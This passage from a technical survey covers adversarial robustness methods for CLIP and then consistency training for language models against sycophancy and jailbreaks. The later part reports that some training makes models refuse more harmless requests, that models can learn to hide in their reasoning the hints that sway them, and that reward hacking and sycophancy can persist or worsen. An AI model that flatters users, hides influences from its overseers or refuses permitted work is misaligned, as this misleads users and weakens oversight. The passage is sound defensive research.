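Later methods differ mainly in what they take from the frozen model. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares seven of them, including its own, TRAG. The figures are averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The budget was 2/255 in both training and testing, and the same two kinds of attack were run for 20 steps each.

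| Method | What it matches to the frozen model | Small CLIP, clean | Small CLIP, robust | Large CLIP, clean | Large CLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Nothing | 49.20% | 26.33% | 64.12% | 39.99% |
| TGA-ZSR | Which parts of the image matter for the text | 52.57% | 29.32% | 60.82% | 40.34% |
| PMG-AFT | Predictions | 54.08% | 31.99% | 63.85% | 43.40% |
| AGFT | Softened predictions | 56.35% | 33.60% | 67.37% | 46.78% |
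| FARE | Representations | 57.09% | 29.34% | 69.06% | 45.03% |
| QT-AFT | Representations, with captions added | 56.07% | 29.86% | 69.05% | 45.36% |
| TRAG | Representations, weighted by direction | 59.60% | 35.09% | 70.78% | 49.54% |

To see why the choice matters, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the new representation of a perturbed image and the frozen model's representation of the original, with both scaled to length one. Matching representations penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$, which treats all directions alike. Matching predictions with a KL divergence penalises, for small $\Delta$, approximately

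$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the vector of text $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the frozen model gives it, and $\tau$ is the temperature. This counts only movement that changes how the image ranks the listed texts. It also depends on confidence. With two texts, the product $p_ip_j$ is 0.25 when the frozen model is undecided but only 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty for the same movement is about 25 times weaker.

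TRAG tries to combine the wide coverage of representation matching with the focus of prediction matching. It calculates how the vectors of the 1,000 ImageNet class names change when the text encoder's input changes slightly, and penalises movement of an image's vector more heavily in the directions where the class-name vectors change most. It adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss, so it needs labels.

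The weighting contributes little. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with plain representation matching and changed nothing else, the small encoder still reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, both within a point of TRAG. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE must therefore come from other differences, probably the labelled loss and the longer training.

Differences in training also affect the older methods' scores. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which introduced QT-AFT, notes that TeCoA originally trained for ten passes with a two-step attack, and that the settings Schlarmann and colleagues chose work better. Cui and colleagues ran TeCoA for ten passes, which suggests they used the older settings. That may be why FARE is about five points more robust than TeCoA on the large encoder here, although the two were nearly equal at 2/255 in the earlier comparison.

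The methods differ more in tests with LLaVA. Under the stronger of two attacks on captioning, LLaVA scored 73.5 with TRAG, 71.3 with QT-AFT and 70.1 with FARE, but only 38.4 with AGFT and 35.8 with PMG-AFT. With TeCoA, which has no frozen reference, it scored 40.4. Matching predictions over class names, as AGFT and PMG-AFT do, improved classification but did not help with captioning, which requires more information about an image than its class.

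### From a small displacement to a stable answer

If an encoder hardly moves under attack, a smooth enough classifier on top of it hardly moves either. Suppose that no allowed perturbation moves the encoder's output by more than $r$, and that the function $h$ applied to that output has Lipschitz constant $L$. Then

$$|h(\phi(x+\delta))-h(\phi(x))|\;\le\;L\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\;\le\;L\,r.$$

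If $h$ is the gap between two classes' logits, the prediction cannot switch between them as long as $Lr$ is smaller than the gap on the clean image, as in the input-margin bound. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version of this bound for CLIP, showing that moving an image's vector by a distance $r$ changes its cosine similarity with any text's vector by at most $2r$ divided by the image vector's original length.

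This guarantee is very weak at the distances that real encoders' representations move. For image vectors of length one and two texts 60 degrees apart, the constant $L$ for the gap between the two cosines is 1. Cui and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 0.194 between FARE's representations of attacked images and the frozen model's representations of the originals, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.44. At that distance, the bound would cover only images with a cosine gap above 0.44. Few natural photographs could have a gap that large, because their cosine with a short matching caption is typically only about 0.3.

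The bound is weak because it assumes that every movement goes in the most harmful direction. In the same measurements, FARE stayed closest to the frozen model but kept only 39.7% of its correct predictions under attack. TRAG moved further (squared distance 0.271) and kept 46.3%, while AGFT moved much further (0.613) and kept 45.0%.

The bound also requires the true maximum displacement, which PGD may not find. A small displacement on training images does not guarantee a small one on test images. And a stable answer can be wrong, because the bound does not depend on the correct label.

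Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, build on this bound by replacing $r$ with a contrastive loss. Two vectors of length one with cosine $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, and a low contrastive loss between clean and perturbed images implies a high cosine. If $\ell$ is that loss, $M$ the number of negatives and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's cross-entropy, the theorem limits the average increase in cross-entropy under attack to

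$$L\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-\ell\big)}.$$

With a temperature of 0.1 and a thousand negatives, a contrastive loss of zero still allows a displacement of 0.79. (This version of the loss leaves the positive pair out of the denominator, so it can fall below zero, and the limit then tightens.)

CRoPD, the method that follows from the theorem, leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and puts a small auto-encoder in front of it. An auto-encoder compresses an image into a vector and reconstructs the image from that vector. This one is trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping the contrastive loss between the compressed vectors of clean and perturbed images low. The constant $L$ must then account for every computation after the compressed vector, including the whole pre-trained model, so it could be very large.

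On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CRoPD raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 1.19% to 40.31% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. The reported accuracy under AutoAttack is higher, at 66.05%, which points to a fault in the test, as it did for MOREL. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.59% under PGD but 18.25% under AutoAttack, no better than the 18.48% of an auto-encoder trained only to reconstruct images. These results are too inconsistent to show that the contrastive term made the system robust.

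### Language models and altered prompts

A language model can also be trained to match its own response to an unaltered prompt. This is useful because adding irrelevant text to a prompt can change the model's answer. Some models agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer, which researchers call sycophancy. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with text that gets the model to comply. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used two methods of this kind to reduce both problems.

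Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which records the model's answer to the plain prompt before training. It then uses cross-entropy to train the model to give the same answer to the altered prompt. Cross-entropy thus serves as a similarity objective, as it does in stability training.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the vectors that the model computes internally. If $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the vector at word position $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the frozen initial parameters, the loss is

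$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2,$$

averaged over all layers and over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. This resembles FARE's loss, but the altered prompts come from a prepared set instead of a worst-case search.

The table shows results for two Google models. Separate training runs targeted sycophancy (first two columns) and jailbreaks (last two). The last column uses harmless requests that look harmful.

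| Model and training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on a general knowledge test | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
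| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

The methods reduce sycophancy about equally well, but BCT stops far more jailbreaks and makes the models refuse more harmless requests. They also work differently. In sycophancy runs on a smaller Gemma model, BCT *increased* the distance between the internal vectors for plain and altered prompts, yet reduced sycophancy as much as ACT did. As with CLIP, answers can be stable even when representations don't stay close.

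Using the model's own answers as targets can matter a lot. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on the knowledge test fell to 66.4%. But in the jailbreak runs, training on answers from the more recent Gemini 2.0 Flash led to fewer needless refusals than BCT did.

Prompts have no equivalent of the ℓ∞ budget. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while adding a page of text may leave it unchanged, so people have to specify similarity through examples or editing rules. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) replaced, deleted or masked a chosen share of a sentence's content words, then trained a small network on top of a frozen text encoder to recover the original sentence's vector. But they acknowledge that heavy editing can change what a sentence means, so the share of edited words is not a reliable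 measure of similarity. Without a defined set of allowed changes, there is also no worst case to search for. The 2.9% in the table is the success rate of a prepared collection of jailbreaks, some of them new to the model, and an attacker who adapted to the training might do better.

How well a method works depends on the kind of alteration. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied BCT and three methods that match internal states, including ACT, to four new kinds of altered prompt. BCT helped with all four. In conversations where the user kept rejecting the model's answers, BCT nearly eliminated responses that resembled distress, but the other three methods made them more frequent.

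Training a model to match its whole answer to the plain prompt can teach it not to mention the hint in the altered prompt, because the plain prompt's answer never mentions it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint still swayed the model after BCT, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning much less often than before, which makes the influence harder for people to detect. Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. If a model picks the hinted option in 40% of its answers with the hint and 5% without it, training rewards answers that bring the 40% closer to 5%, without constraining their wording. This reduced the influence of new kinds of hint at least as well as BCT did, and the models mostly continued to mention the hints.

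A frozen reference can also pass on bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the way its task is scored, but they made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues had guarded against bad targets by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. This filter requires someone to decide which plain answers are good, so it brings back some of the labelling that a frozen target otherwise avoids.
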